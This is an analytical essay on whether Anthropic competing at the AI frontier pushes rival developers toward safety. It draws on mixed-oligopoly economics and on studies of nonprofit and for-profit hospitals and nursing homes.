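# Does a safety-focused AI developer at the frontier make profit-driven rivals safer?

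## The claim that a safety-focused developer must compete at the frontier

The "race to the top" theory holds that an AI developer that cares about safety can make its rivals safer by competing with them successfully, because they will then copy its safety practices. Its best-known advocate is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which he founded in 2021 with six other former researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Anthropic builds the Claude models, which are among the most capable in the world, and also warns that such models could cause a catastrophe. It explains doing both largely by citing the race to the top.

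The *frontier* means the most capable AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. A *mission-driven developer* is an AI company that says it will sometimes put a stated goal, such as safety, ahead of profit.

Economists have long studied a similar question about hospitals. In many American cities, a charitable hospital competes with one owned by shareholders, and researchers have asked whether the charity makes its rival better, worse or no different. They call a market with few firms, at least one of which does not aim to maximise profit, a *mixed oligopoly*. If Anthropic does sometimes put safety first, frontier AI is also a mixed oligopoly.

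### What Anthropic has said

Anthropic has given several reasons for being at the frontier, and one can fail without the others failing. The earliest full statement, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), is mostly about research. It says "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems" and gives four reasons. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models; one is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge the answer. Researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of the danger will probably come only from working on them. Anthropic added in a footnote that renting access to another company's model would not be enough, because studying a model's internals and training requires having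 one's own systems.

None of those four grounds concerns rivals. A company could accept them all, do its research in private and leave the rest of the industry unchanged. The 2023 statement comes closest to explaining how the company might influence other developers with a remark that they may invest more in safety if safety research also makes models more valuable. Andy Matuschak raised this gap in notes titled *Anthropic*, asking whether other labs would take any notice of safety work the company published, and why.

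By 2024, influence on other developers had become central to the argument. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei described the race to the top as an attempt to "push the other players to do the right thing by setting an example". His example was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what is going on inside an AI model. Anthropic paid for an interpretability team for three or four years with no commercial use in sight, and published the results. Other companies then started teams too. Amodei thought some did so because the work inspired them, and others because they did not want to look less responsible than Anthropic. He accepted that Anthropic lost an advantage as a result, and said it then had to invent something others were not yet doing.

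Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives a third reason. It calls the company's position a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground". This argument concerns which companies are at the frontier, so it could be sound even if no rival changed its conduct. *Two Anthropics*, by the blogger Philipp Dubach, also separates this argument from the claim that a safety-focused developer makes its rivals safer, and says the case depends on the latter. That seems right, because if any one of several developers could cause a disaster, replacing a careless company with a careful one removes only part of the danger.

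Amodei (2026) gave the latest restatement of the claim on 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He described the race to the top as setting an example of responsible conduct and then relying on "market-like forces" to get competitors to follow it, and denied that it means building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The benefit, he said, should be measured against the risk there would be if Anthropic did not exist. He was more guarded about the need to lead than summaries of his view usually suggest. He wrote that the effect is stronger for the leading company, but added in a footnote that it still works to some extent from behind. He conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

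Two months earlier, the theory's main advocate had argued that competition on safety was no longer enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described the same aim, "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", but argued that companies now also had to slow the growth of capabilities. Parts of that would need coordination across the industry and help from governments.

### Four steps and three channels

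Taken apart, the claim is a chain of four propositions:

1. The developer's presence changes what its rivals do.
2. The change is towards safety.
3. The effect needs a position at the frontier.
4. The gain exceeds the harm of adding one more strong competitor.

Evidence for one of these propositions is often weak evidence for the next. Rivals might react to a careful competitor by leaving the cautious customers to it and pursuing everyone else, which would be a real effect in the wrong direction. *Discipline* here means an improvement in a rival's price, quality or safety caused by the mission-driven firm's presence. If one accepts Amodei's footnote, the proposition about the frontier is a matter of degree and depends on how fast a developer's influence on rivals weakens as it falls further behind the leader.

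Anthropic and its chief executive have proposed three channels for the pull, and they depend on a frontier position to different extents.

Amodei gives the most detail about competition for staff and customers. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks each one to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Almost without fail, he reports, those companies soon become more interested in it. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible because a few hundred researchers are worth a great deal to these firms. In the commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about such practices, since a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known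 for.

Amodei makes a weaker claim about customers, saying only that a similar dynamic sometimes operates, and there is good reason to expect a weaker effect. A buyer whose AI system invents facts or deletes files suffers the damage and can switch supplier, but the same buyer would bear very little of the damage from a supplier's carelessness about bioweapons. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and seller an *externality*, and the catastrophes that worry Anthropic are extremely large externalities. Customers might therefore push the industry towards reliable products while doing almost nothing about the dangers that led Anthropic's founders to start the company.

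The second channel is imitation. Once a developer publishes a safety method, others can adopt it for much less than it cost to invent. The inventor may not need to be in the lead for this, because rivals can learn a technique just as easily from a company six months behind, provided it works on the strongest models. But a company that is behind cannot prove that a developer can adopt the technique and still win customers, and this proof is the part of the theory that requires commercial success.

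Governments are the third channel. Anthropic has a *safety framework*, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. In it, the company pledged not to release models above certain capability levels until it had adequate protections. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei hoped that this would push competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. Amodei adds that publishing detailed analyses of risk improves public oversight. This channel is potentially the strongest, because a law would bind even rivals that had not been persuaded. Being at the frontier probably helps here too, since a company that trains the most capable models can describe their dangers from direct experience.

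### The objection from racing

The main objection is that another strong competitor makes everybody go faster. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had to avoid a situation in which safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies, and called the trade-off difficult. Its response at that time included delaying the release of the first Claude and generally not publishing its capabilities research. It had trained Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, and began to deploy it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

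Mowshowitz raised the objection to the 2026 restatement. He wrote that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, and that this induces other companies to run both races. He thinks this is a poor trade because the safety standard Anthropic calls the top is badly inadequate. He also used Amodei's footnote to argue against him, saying that a company doesn't need to be first if it can raise other companies' safety standards from second place.

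This disagreement is much more about how hard safety is than about how rivals behave. Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks very small. If so, spreading those choices through the industry is very valuable, and losing some time does relatively little harm. If present methods fall far short of what superhuman systems will require, developers need more time than they have, and adopting Anthropic's good habits will not make up for losing some of it. Two people could agree on every fact about how OpenAI responds to Anthropic and still disagree about whether spreading those habits justifies the lost time.

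Other critics object to the company's incentives. Matuschak complained that the 2023 statement did not discuss them, although founders, funders and employees would face enormous pressure to accelerate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public while advertising a $30 trillion market. He doubted that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei was sincere.

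Anthropic's defence depends on the claim that powerful AI is "coming regardless". If other companies would have reached the same capabilities at nearly the same time, Anthropic added little speed and any improvement in safety had almost no downside. This fits awkwardly with the race-to-the-top theory, which requires rivals to watch Anthropic closely and respond to it. Rivals who respond to its interpretability team will presumably also respond to its new models, and more directly, because a better model takes revenue from them within weeks. For the defence to hold, Anthropic must have a strong influence on its rivals' safety and a weak one on their speed. That is possible, for example if rivals were already moving as fast as their computing budgets allowed, but it is not a safe assumption.

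### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and the Trust

Most of the economic evidence concerns nonprofits, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is a nonprofit in the way most private American hospitals are. A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it has no shareholders to receive the surplus, which must go back into the organisation's purpose. A nonprofit hospital cannot sell a stake in itself, so to expand it has to borrow, seek donations or save up.

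Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a company with shareholders and a written public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, explains that Delaware law requires directors to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Because the requirement doesn't set how much weight each should get, a board is on firm legal ground if it gives up revenue for safety and, within wide limits, even if it seldom does. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the design as intended to commit the company to safety while still allowing profits for investors.

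Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no money at stake would choose most of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five such members with the power to select a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), counts seven board seats in October 2026, before the share sale. Four belonged to the Trust, and one of those was vacant.

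The Trust's control has limits. Anthropic planned to give a company owned by its seven co-founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Fortune (2026) had reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust arrangement. As Fortune also notes, OpenAI likewise pairs a controlling body that has a mission with a public benefit corporation. That body is a nonprofit foundation, but the business that trains and sells the models has shareholders.

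Both companies can make their investors rich, which a nonprofit hospital by definition cannot do. They don't need to pay dividends, since a rising share price is enough. The results from hospitals and nursing homes come from firms under a legal restraint that AI developers have chosen not to adopt, which is a reason to expect weaker effects in AI. It is not a decisive one, because some nonprofit hospitals behave much like businesses, and founders who hold half the votes could in principle sacrifice more profit than a cautious hospital board would.

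### Why health care, and what to compare

Researchers call the effect of one firm's ownership type on its competitors' behavior a *spillover*, which can be good or bad. They usually study spillovers in health care because firms there with different kinds of owner share local markets. A nonprofit, a for-profit and a county hospital may operate within a few miles of one another, treat similar patients and bill the same insurers. The mix varies across hundreds of local markets, so researchers can use records of staffing, inspections and deaths to compare for-profit nursing homes that face many nonprofit competitors with those that face few.

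Such comparisons have a common weakness, *selection*. Different types of firms choose different places and customers, so a difference between two markets may not be caused by ownership. For example, if nonprofit nursing homes tend to open in prosperous suburbs, nearby for-profit homes may be better than average because families there have money and complain effectively. In that case, the for-profit homes would be just as good if the nonprofits closed.

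The researchers who choose Anthropic presumably cared about safety before they joined. If Anthropic did not exist, some of them would be at OpenAI or Google, arguing for caution from inside. Anthropic's apparent good example could therefore come partly from drawing careful people away from the companies it hopes to improve. If so, a rival might be less safe because of Anthropic, even while it copies Anthropic's policies.

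Frontier models have roughly one world market, with a handful of firms and a few years of history, so researchers cannot compare outcomes across hundreds of places. Evidence that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI would not show whether Anthropic changed OpenAI's behavior. Evidence that OpenAI adopted a practice after Anthropic did would be a little better, but both companies may have been reacting to the same regulators or the same accident.

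The right comparison is with the same market in a different state. Let R stand for the total risk from all developers together, and consider three versions of the industry: one with the mission-driven developer at the frontier, one with the same developer some distance behind, and one without it. The claim that Anthropic's existence makes the world safer is

R(frontier) < R(absent).

The claim that it must compete at the frontier is a different inequality,

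R(frontier) < R(behind).

Amodei's statement about what the risk would be if Anthropic did not exist concerns the first inequality. The second is harder to satisfy, because a developer behind the frontier still has some influence on rivals and speeds up the race less. Moving up to the frontier lowers total risk only if the added influence reduces risk by more than the added speed increases it. A study that compares markets with and without a nonprofit cannot test this condition, however well it corrects for selection.

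## Models of price and visible quality when one firm does not maximise profit

In a model, economists can change one firm's aim and leave the rest of the market as it was, which nobody can do with the AI industry. They can also compare a mission-driven firm at the top of the market with the same firm lower down. In most of these models, the mission-driven firm is state-owned and maximises *welfare*, which is what the goods are worth to buyers minus what they cost to make. Prices are not part of that sum because they only move money from buyers to firms. No AI developer is this public-spirited, so the models are a fairly easy test of the idea that a mission-driven firm disciplines its rivals.

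### Output and price

De Fraja and Delbono (1989), in *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly*, model one public firm competing with several private ones. All the firms sell the same product, the price falls as total output rises, and each extra unit costs a firm more than the last. Every firm makes its *best response*, the choice that best serves its aim given what its rivals do.

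Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, and each firm's cost is half its output squared. A firm that makes 25 units can then make one more for about 25. A profit-maximiser whose rival makes r units picks the output q that maximises

q(100 − q − r) − q²/2,

and the answer is q = (100 − r)/3. When both firms do this, each makes 25 units, the price is 50, and each earns 937.5.

If one firm maximises welfare instead, it expands until the cost of its last unit equals the price, which gives q = (100 − r)/2. It makes 40 units, the rival cuts back to 20, and the price falls to 40. The table adds a firm that gives equal weight to welfare and its own profit.

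| | Two profit-maximisers | One weighs welfare and profit equally | One maximises welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission-driven firm's output | 25 | 30.8 | 40 |
| Rival's output | 25 | 23.1 | 20 |
| Price | 50 | 46.2 | 40 |
| Mission-driven firm's profit | 937.5 | 946.7 | 800 |
| Rival's profit | 937.5 | 798.8 | 600 |
| Welfare | 3,125 | 3,195 | 3,200 |

The mission-driven firm has forced the rival to cut its price from 50 to 40. The rival also produces a fifth less than before, so all of the extra output comes from the mission-driven firm.

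Buyers gain 550 from the change and the two firms together lose 475, so welfare rises by 75, or 2.4%. The gain is small because the welfare-maximiser produces too large a share of the output. Its last unit costs 40 to make, while the rival could have made another for about 20.

This waste explains why the half-committed firm achieves 94% of the welfare gain with less than half of the price cut. In the same example, welfare peaks at 3,214 when the firm puts 80% of the weight on welfare and 20% on its own profit. Matsumura (1998) proved a general version of this result. Poyago-Theotoky's survey *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* summarises it as showing that a public firm with private competitors should always give some weight to profit. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, whose directors have to balance a mission against the interests of stockholders, is closer to a firm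 that weighs both welfare and profit than to one that maximises welfare alone.

The half-committed firm also earns slightly more than it would by pursuing profit alone, because its rival expects it to produce a lot and so produces less, leaving it more of the market. A mission can therefore increase a firm's profit if rivals believe in it. But the mission in this model is to sell more at a lower price, which customers like. The result doesn't show that a mission to take expensive precautions would also increase profit.

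The pressure that a welfare-maximising public firm puts on a private rival depends on their costs. If every unit costs the same and both firms are equally efficient, the public firm sells to the whole market at cost and the private firm produces nothing. If the public firm's units cost 10 each and the private firm's cost nothing, the price falls to 10 and the private firm produces 10 units, compared with about 37 if its rival had the same costs but maximised profit. Cremer, Marchand and Thisse (1989) gave firms a fixed cost and required the public ones to stay within a budget. As Poyago-Theotoky explains, the budget limits how far the public firms can expand and therefore how much good they can do. AI developers have very large fixed costs and have to satisfy investors, so they probably have even less room to expand.

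### Quality that buyers can see

Safety is more like quality than like output, so models in which firms choose quality are closer to the question about AI. Profit-seeking firms tend to choose the wrong level of quality even when buyers can judge it perfectly. An improvement benefits all of a firm's customers, but the firm cares mainly about those wavering between it and a competitor, because the improvement can decide whether they buy from it. Firms also have a reason to make their products different, since firms with similar products are more likely to start a price war.

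Grilo (1994), in *Mixed Duopoly under Vertical Differenciation*, proved that a public firm competing in such a market can bring about the best possible outcome. Laine and Ma (2017), in *Quality and competition between public and private firms*, worked out when this happens for a much wider range of buyers. In their model, a public and a private firm choose their qualities at the same time, see each other's choices, and then set prices. Every buyer buys one unit, and a buyer with valuation v gets a benefit of vq − p from a product of quality q at price p.

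If valuations are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and unit cost is half of quality squared, each buyer's ideal quality, counting its cost, equals that buyer's valuation. Two profit-maximisers choose qualities of 0.75, below every buyer's ideal, and 2.25, above every buyer's ideal. They move this far apart to avoid competing on price. If one firm maximises welfare instead, the qualities are 1.25 and 1.75, each the ideal for the average customer of the firm that offers it. Laine and Ma computed a case with the same form of cost and valuations between 10 and 11, and found qualities of 10.25 and 10.75, the same pattern shifted up by nine.

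The welfare-maximiser can sell either the better or the worse product. If it sells the better one, its rival's quality rises to 1.25, from the 0.75 that the lower-quality firm would offer if both maximised profit. If it sells the worse one, its rival's quality falls to 1.75, from the 2.25 that the higher-quality firm would offer if both maximised profit. Both changes benefit society in this example because they bring the rival's quality into the range that buyers would ideally choose. Raising quality from 2 to 2.25, for instance, adds 0.53 to the cost of a unit but is worth at most 0.5 to any buyer. These comparisons assume that the rival keeps its rank. A firm that led at 2.25 and lost the top position to the welfare-maximiser would drop to 1.25.

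The rival's best response follows from a short calculation. Let the mission-driven firm offer quality q and the rival a higher quality r. The welfare-maximiser sets its price so that the difference between the two prices equals the difference between the two unit costs, because buyers then choose the better product only if it is worth the extra cost. The buyer who is indifferent between the products has the valuation

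v* = (r²/2 − q²/2)/(r − q) = (q + r)/2.

Everyone with a higher valuation buys from the rival, so it has 2 − v* customers. A price rise of one unit would cost it 1/(r − q) of them, which makes its most profitable margin over cost (r − q)(2 − v*). Multiplying the margin by the number of customers gives its profit:

(r − q)(2 − (q + r)/2)².

A higher r widens the gap between the products, so the rival can charge a larger margin, but it loses customers. Profit is greatest where r − q = 2 − (q + r)/2, which rearranges to

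r = (4 + q)/3.

If the rival sells the worse product, the same steps give r = (2 + q)/3. Either way, the rival changes its quality by one third as much as the mission-driven firm does. If the mission-driven firm raises its quality by 0.3, the rival raises its own by 0.1.

A profit-seeking competitor would produce the same one-third response, so the response alone does not show that the mission causes a race to the top. Between two profit-maximisers, the better firm's best response is (6 + q)/3 and the worse firm's is q/3, so each firm raises its quality by a third of a point when the other raises its own by one point. When a welfare-maximiser takes the high end instead, its pricing raises the rival's quality by two thirds of a point. The welfare-maximiser also offers a quality of 1.75, where a profit-maximiser would have offered 2.25, and this lowers the rival's quality by a sixth of a point.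 On net, the rival's quality rises by half a point, from 0.75 to 1.25, even though the leader's product is worse than a profit-maximiser's would have been.

Pricing has this effect because it removes the reward for being different. When a firm moves away from a profit-seeking competitor, the competitor uses the extra distance to raise its margin, which sends some customers back to the first firm. The welfare-maximiser instead keeps the price difference equal to the cost difference, so a rival that moves away loses customers three times as fast. Each firm still serves half the market, but margins fall from 0.75 to 0.25 and the rival's profit falls by two thirds. If the mission-driven firm sold at cost, the rival would choose quality by the same formula.

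The model bears on whether a mission-driven developer has to be at the frontier, because in it a firm with the worse product pulls the leader by exactly as much per step as a leader pulls a follower. This supports Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, but not his view that the effect is stronger for the leading company.

Whether welfare is higher with the public firm at the low-quality or the high-quality end of the market depends on the buyers. Laine and Ma compared three pairs of markets. One market in each pair had mostly buyers who care little about quality, and the other was its mirror image. In all three pairs, welfare was higher when the public firm served the end with most of the buyers. They also found that when the outcome is not ideal, both firms' qualities are too high or both are too low. If both are too low, a public firm that commits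 early to a higher quality raises the private firm's quality too. This is probably the result in this literature closest to what Anthropic hopes to do, but it applies only if the industry's quality is too low to begin with.

### Other aims and other costs

In the model above, a better product costs more to make per unit. Better AI models also cost more to run, but much of their quality comes from research and training, which a developer pays for once. Lutz and Pezzino (2010), in *Mixed oligopoly, vertical product differentiation and fixed quality-dependent costs*, treated the cost of quality as fixed and allowed some people to buy nothing. Their public firm maximises welfare only when it chooses quality, and its managers then maximise profit when they sell the product. They suggested the example of a public hospital where doctors decide on quality and business managers set prices.

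The direction of the rival's response turned out to depend on how the firms compete after they have chosen quality.

| After choosing quality, firms compete on | Rival sells | Rival's quality against a profit-maximiser | Rival's quality against the public firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | the better product | 0.253 | 0.278 |
| Price | the worse product | 0.048 | 0.053 |
| Quantity | the better product | 0.252 | 0.250 |
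| Quantity | the worse product | 0.090 | 0.077 |

When firms compete on price, the rival's quality rises by about a tenth, whether the public firm sells the higher- or lower-quality product. When each firm decides how much to sell and the market sets the price, the rival's quality falls, though only slightly if the rival has the better product. AI developers post prices, which resembles the first case, but when they run short of chips they have to decide how much to supply, which resembles the second. It isn't obvious which case describes them better.

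Lutz and Pezzino also found that welfare was higher when the public firm sold the better product than when it sold the worse one. Under price competition, welfare was 0.0771 with the public firm selling the better product, 0.0765 with it selling the worse one and 0.0691 with two profit-maximisers, so nearly all of the benefit came from having the public firm in the market at all. Its position mattered much more under quantity competition, where the figures were 0.0702, 0.0632 and 0.0624 respectively. Under price competition, the public firm also made a profit selling the better product and a loss selling the worse one. A company that depends on investors could not sustain that loss for long, which is a better argument for being at the frontier than the small difference in welfare.

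Real nonprofits rarely maximise welfare. *Mixed Competition and Welfare under Various Nonprofit Objectives* (Brhlíková, 2006) models a nonprofit that has to break even and maximises one of three things: its own quality, its quality multiplied by its market share, or the sum of quality multiplied by market share across both firms. The nonprofit sold the better product in all three cases, with a quality between 0.215 and 0.232. The for-profit rival's quality was 0.031 when the nonprofit maximised its own quality, and about 0.017 under the other two aims.

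When both firms in Brhlíková's model are for-profit, the worse product should have a quality of about 0.024, not the 0.036 that the paper gives. At 0.036, the firm selling it could raise its profit by more than a third by cutting quality to about 0.024. Solving the model again with the same costs gives qualities of 0.127 and 0.024, exactly half of those that Lutz and Pezzino found with costs half as high. Compared with 0.024, the rival's quality is more than a quarter higher when the nonprofit cares only about quality, and more than a quarter lower when the nonprofit also wants many customers. Compared with 0.036, it is lower in both cases.

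The corrected result makes sense because a nonprofit that wants a large market share gives up a little quality, cuts its price a lot and attracts people who would otherwise have bought from the rival. The rival is left with the customers who care least about quality, and it makes a product to suit them. A developer that wants its careful model to reach as many people as possible could have the same effect on a competitor. Buyers were still better off in the two cases where the rival's quality fell, so a mission can help the public even when it lowers the rival's quality.

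Poyago-Theotoky summarises two hospital models with other outcomes. In one, by Stenbacka and Tombak (2020), a nonprofit maximises the benefit to its own patients. It usually offers standard quality while the for-profit hospital offers premium quality, and every patient is treated. If upgrading is cheap and the difference in quality is fairly small, the nonprofit offers premium quality, the for-profit offers standard quality, and some patients go untreated. A firm that puts its users first may therefore have good reasons not to offer the highest quality.

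Ghandour and Straume (2020) modelled three hospitals: a public one that maximises welfare, a private one with public funding and a private one without. A regulator sets the price for the first two. When it raises that price, the public hospital lowers its quality and at least one of the private hospitals raises its own. More intense competition raises quality at the publicly funded private hospital. In this model, a change in payment rules can lower a mission-driven provider's quality while raising a rival's, so a rival may improve for reasons other than the provider's example.

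These models give good support to the idea that a mission-driven firm changes its rivals' behaviour, which happens in nearly every version. They give much weaker support to the idea that the change is for the better. Its direction depends on how firms compete, who the buyers are and what the mission is, and nobody has measured these well for AI.

### More than two firms

Frontier AI has a handful of developers, and several of the encouraging results require exactly two firms. In the output example, the welfare-maximiser raises welfare if it has one or two private rivals and lowers it if it has three or more. With three rivals, the price still falls from 33.3 to 28.6, but welfare also falls, from 3,889 to 3,878. Four profit-maximisers already compete quite hard, so there is less to correct, while the welfare-maximiser still takes production away from firms that could produce more cheaply.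 De Fraja and Delbono proved more generally that, when there are enough firms, a public firm that wants to maximise welfare should act as if it wanted to maximise profit.

Cremer, Marchand and Thisse (1991) found a stranger pattern for firms that sell different products. In their model, firms choose positions along a line, and buyers prefer a firm close to them. Laine and Ma note that such models are mathematically a special case of quality models, so one can read the positions as qualities on the earlier scale from 1 to 2.

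In *Notes on "Mixed Oligopoly with Differentiated Products"* (Sun and Zheng, 2007), three profit-maximising firms spread out slightly too much on the quality scale, choosing 1.125, 1.5 and 1.875 when the best choices would be about 1.17, 1.5 and 1.83. Replacing one of them with a welfare-maximiser makes the outcome worse wherever it is on the scale, and also increases the private firms' profits. If the welfare-maximiser is in the middle, for example, its rivals move in to 1.25 and 1.75, further from the ideal than before, and each earns 28% more.

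The rivals gain because the welfare-maximiser competes less aggressively. A profit-maximiser in the middle would undercut the rivals on either side. The welfare-maximiser matches their prices, since equal prices divide the buyers efficiently, and the two rivals end up with three quarters of the market instead of just over half. Laine and Ma explain more generally that a third firm causes problems because the firm in the middle has to divide buyers correctly on both sides with a single price.

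Two later accounts agree that one public firm raises welfare in a market of two firms or more than six, but not in a market of three, four or five. They differ on a market of exactly six, where Sun and Zheng report a benefit and Laine and Ma do not. According to Poyago-Theotoky, Cremer and Maldonado (2013) found a similar pattern for schools: one public school among two gives the best outcome, but one among three gives lower welfare than three private schools.

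These thresholds depend on particular assumptions about costs and buyers, so they can't be applied directly to AI. But they show that a result from a market of two firms can reverse when a third firm enters. An argument that considers only Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore not hold once Google and other developers are included.

### Safety that buyers do not pay for

In all these quality models, buyers want quality and pay for it. This seriously limits how well the models apply to AI, because much of AI safety prevents externalities, which do the buyer little or no harm.

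Buyers pay mostly for capability, along with reliability. If quality means capability, the one-third response implies that when a mission-driven developer releases a better model, its rivals release better models too. This is the racing objection, and the formula supports it at least as well as it supports the race to the top.

The output example shows what happens when one firm takes a precaution that buyers ignore. Two profit-maximisers again start by making 25 units each at a price of 50. One then takes a precaution that costs 10 per unit and protects only third parties. Its best response becomes (90 − r)/3, while the other firm's is still (100 − r)/3. The careful firm's output falls to 21.25, the rival's rises to 26.25, and the price rises to 52.5. The careful firm's profit falls from 937.5 to about 677, while the rival's rises to about 1,034. The rival sells more and earns more without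 becoming any safer.

Even so, the precaution may reduce the risk to third parties. The number of units made without it falls from 50 to 26.25, so total risk falls too if each such unit is equally risky. If the careful firm left the market, the rival would make 33.3 such units. The careful firm therefore reduces the risk by taking business from the careless one, and it would reduce it further by accepting a lower profit. If it took the precaution and expanded until its price only just covered the cost of its last unit, it would make 34 units and the rival 22. This argument for taking part does not require rivals to copy the precaution. But it assumes that risk is proportional to sales, which is doubtful for a catastrophe that any one developer could cause, and it ignores how competition affects the speed of development.

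The rival has no reason to copy the precaution. Poyago-Theotoky describes models of pollution with the same structure, in which firms can pay to reduce their emissions and the government taxes whatever they still emit. A private firm cuts emissions until the next cut would cost more than the tax it saves. With no tax, it makes no cuts, however clean its public competitor is. A public firm that takes the damage into account can still do good by cutting its own emissions and keeping output up, but its example doesn't change what cuts are worth to the private firm.

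Suppose buyers can tell which products are made with a safety precaution and will pay extra for them. A profit-seeking firm then adopts the precaution if the extra payment per unit is larger than the cost, and refuses if it is smaller, whatever the other firm does. A mission-driven developer can therefore make its rivals safer only by lowering the cost or raising the payment. Publishing a safety method lowers the cost. Persuading customers to demand safety raises the payment, and recruits who turn down careless employers, or laws that fine those employers, have the same effect as a larger payment. If the developer's research cuts the cost of the precaution from 10 to 4 per unit, rivals still refuse it when buyers will pay only 3 extra, but all of them adopt it when buyers will pay 5.

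## Hidden quality, trust and what nonprofits aim for

In the quality models above, buyers know exactly how good each product is. A family choosing a nursing home for a confused parent doesn't know how good each home is, and may never find out. Kenneth Arrow suggested in 1963 that this uncertainty explains why nonprofits are common in health care. *Consumer information and competition between nonprofit and for-profit nursing homes* (Hirth, 1999) built on that idea to show how a trusted seller could raise its competitors' quality.

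### Why buyers might trust a seller that cannot keep the profit

Henry Hansmann (1980) gave the standard version of this argument. The people who control a nonprofit aren't allowed to pay themselves its surplus, so they gain little by secretly cutting quality after a customer has paid. Buyers who can't judge a product's quality can still check whether the seller is a nonprofit.

*Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector* (Malani, Philipson and David, 2003) describes a model of this by Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer (2001). The buyer and seller first agree on a price. The seller then chooses how much effort, e, to put into cutting costs. This effort saves k(e), but each unit of effort also lowers quality by m units in a way that the buyer cannot write into a contract. The owner of a for-profit firm takes the savings in cash. The head of a nonprofit can enjoy them only as perks,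 such as a nicer office, and values each dollar of perks at d, which is less than a dollar. The for-profit keeps cutting until k′(e) = 1, while the nonprofit stops earlier, at d × k′(e) = 1.

Suppose k(e) = 4√e, m = 3 and d = 0.5. The for-profit chooses e = 4, which saves 8 and lowers quality by 12. The nonprofit chooses e = 1, which saves 4 and lowers quality by 3. Buyers expect this, so they will pay the nonprofit 9 more.

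The higher price can make nonprofit status worthwhile for a selfish owner. Let S be the product's value to the buyer before any cuts, minus its cost. After subtracting effort, the owner gets S − 8 from a for-profit and (S + 1)/2 − 1 from a nonprofit, so the nonprofit is better if S is below 15. In a more lucrative market, the owner would give up too much money by choosing a nonprofit. Malani and colleagues give this as a general prediction of the model, and it fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to raise money through companies with shareholders.

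Some evidence from nursing homes supports the premise. *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2012) found that for-profit homes in Minnesota provided lower quality on several measures, especially those that residents and families find hard to observe. But *Demand for Quality in the Presence of Information Frictions* (Cheng, 2023) found that demand for quality in California's nursing homes was very low on average, even though better homes had lower death rates. If families respond so little to quality, a home may gain little by earning their trust.

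Glaeser and Shleifer's model explains why a buyer would choose a nonprofit, but the nonprofit's presence does not improve its for-profit rival. In the example, the for-profit still chooses e = 4.

### How trust could discipline rivals

Hirth added competition between for-profit and nonprofit firms. Brhlíková describes Hirth's model in *Models of competition between one for-profit and one nonprofit firm*. In the model, care is either good or poor, and all buyers want good care. Informed buyers can see the quality, while uninformed buyers know only the price and whether the home is a nonprofit.

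In a simplified example with invented numbers, good care costs 90 to provide and sells for 100, while poor care costs 60. An honest for-profit home earns 10 per resident. A home that charges 100 for poor care earns 40 per resident but loses its informed customers to honest homes, so cheating pays unless at least 75% of a home's customers are informed. If only 30 of every 100 buyers in the market are informed and there are no nonprofits, some for-profit homes will cheat.

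Now suppose that nonprofits open and provide good care. Uninformed buyers move to them because they trust the legal form. Once 60 have moved, the for-profits are left with 30 informed buyers and 10 uninformed ones. With this better-informed group, cheating is no longer profitable, so the for-profits provide good care to all their customers, including the 10 who can't recognise it.

*What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2007) summarises Hirth's result similarly. Nonprofits drive out the for-profits that charge high-quality prices for low quality, which leaves uninformed buyers who still use for-profits better off. The quality gap between the two types can even disappear. A study that finds equally good care at nonprofits and for-profits in the same town therefore does not show that ownership is irrelevant, because the nonprofits may be the reason the for-profits are good.

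Horwitz and Nichols say the result needs "a sufficiently high proportion of nonprofits" but give no figure. The proportion depends on how many buyers are informed and how much a firm can gain by cheating. In the example, sincere nonprofits need 80% of the market when 15% of buyers are informed, 60% when 30% are, and a third when half are. Grabowski and Hirth (2003) tested the prediction in *Competitive spillovers across nonprofit and profit nursing homes* and found that quality at for-profit homes rose with the nonprofit share.

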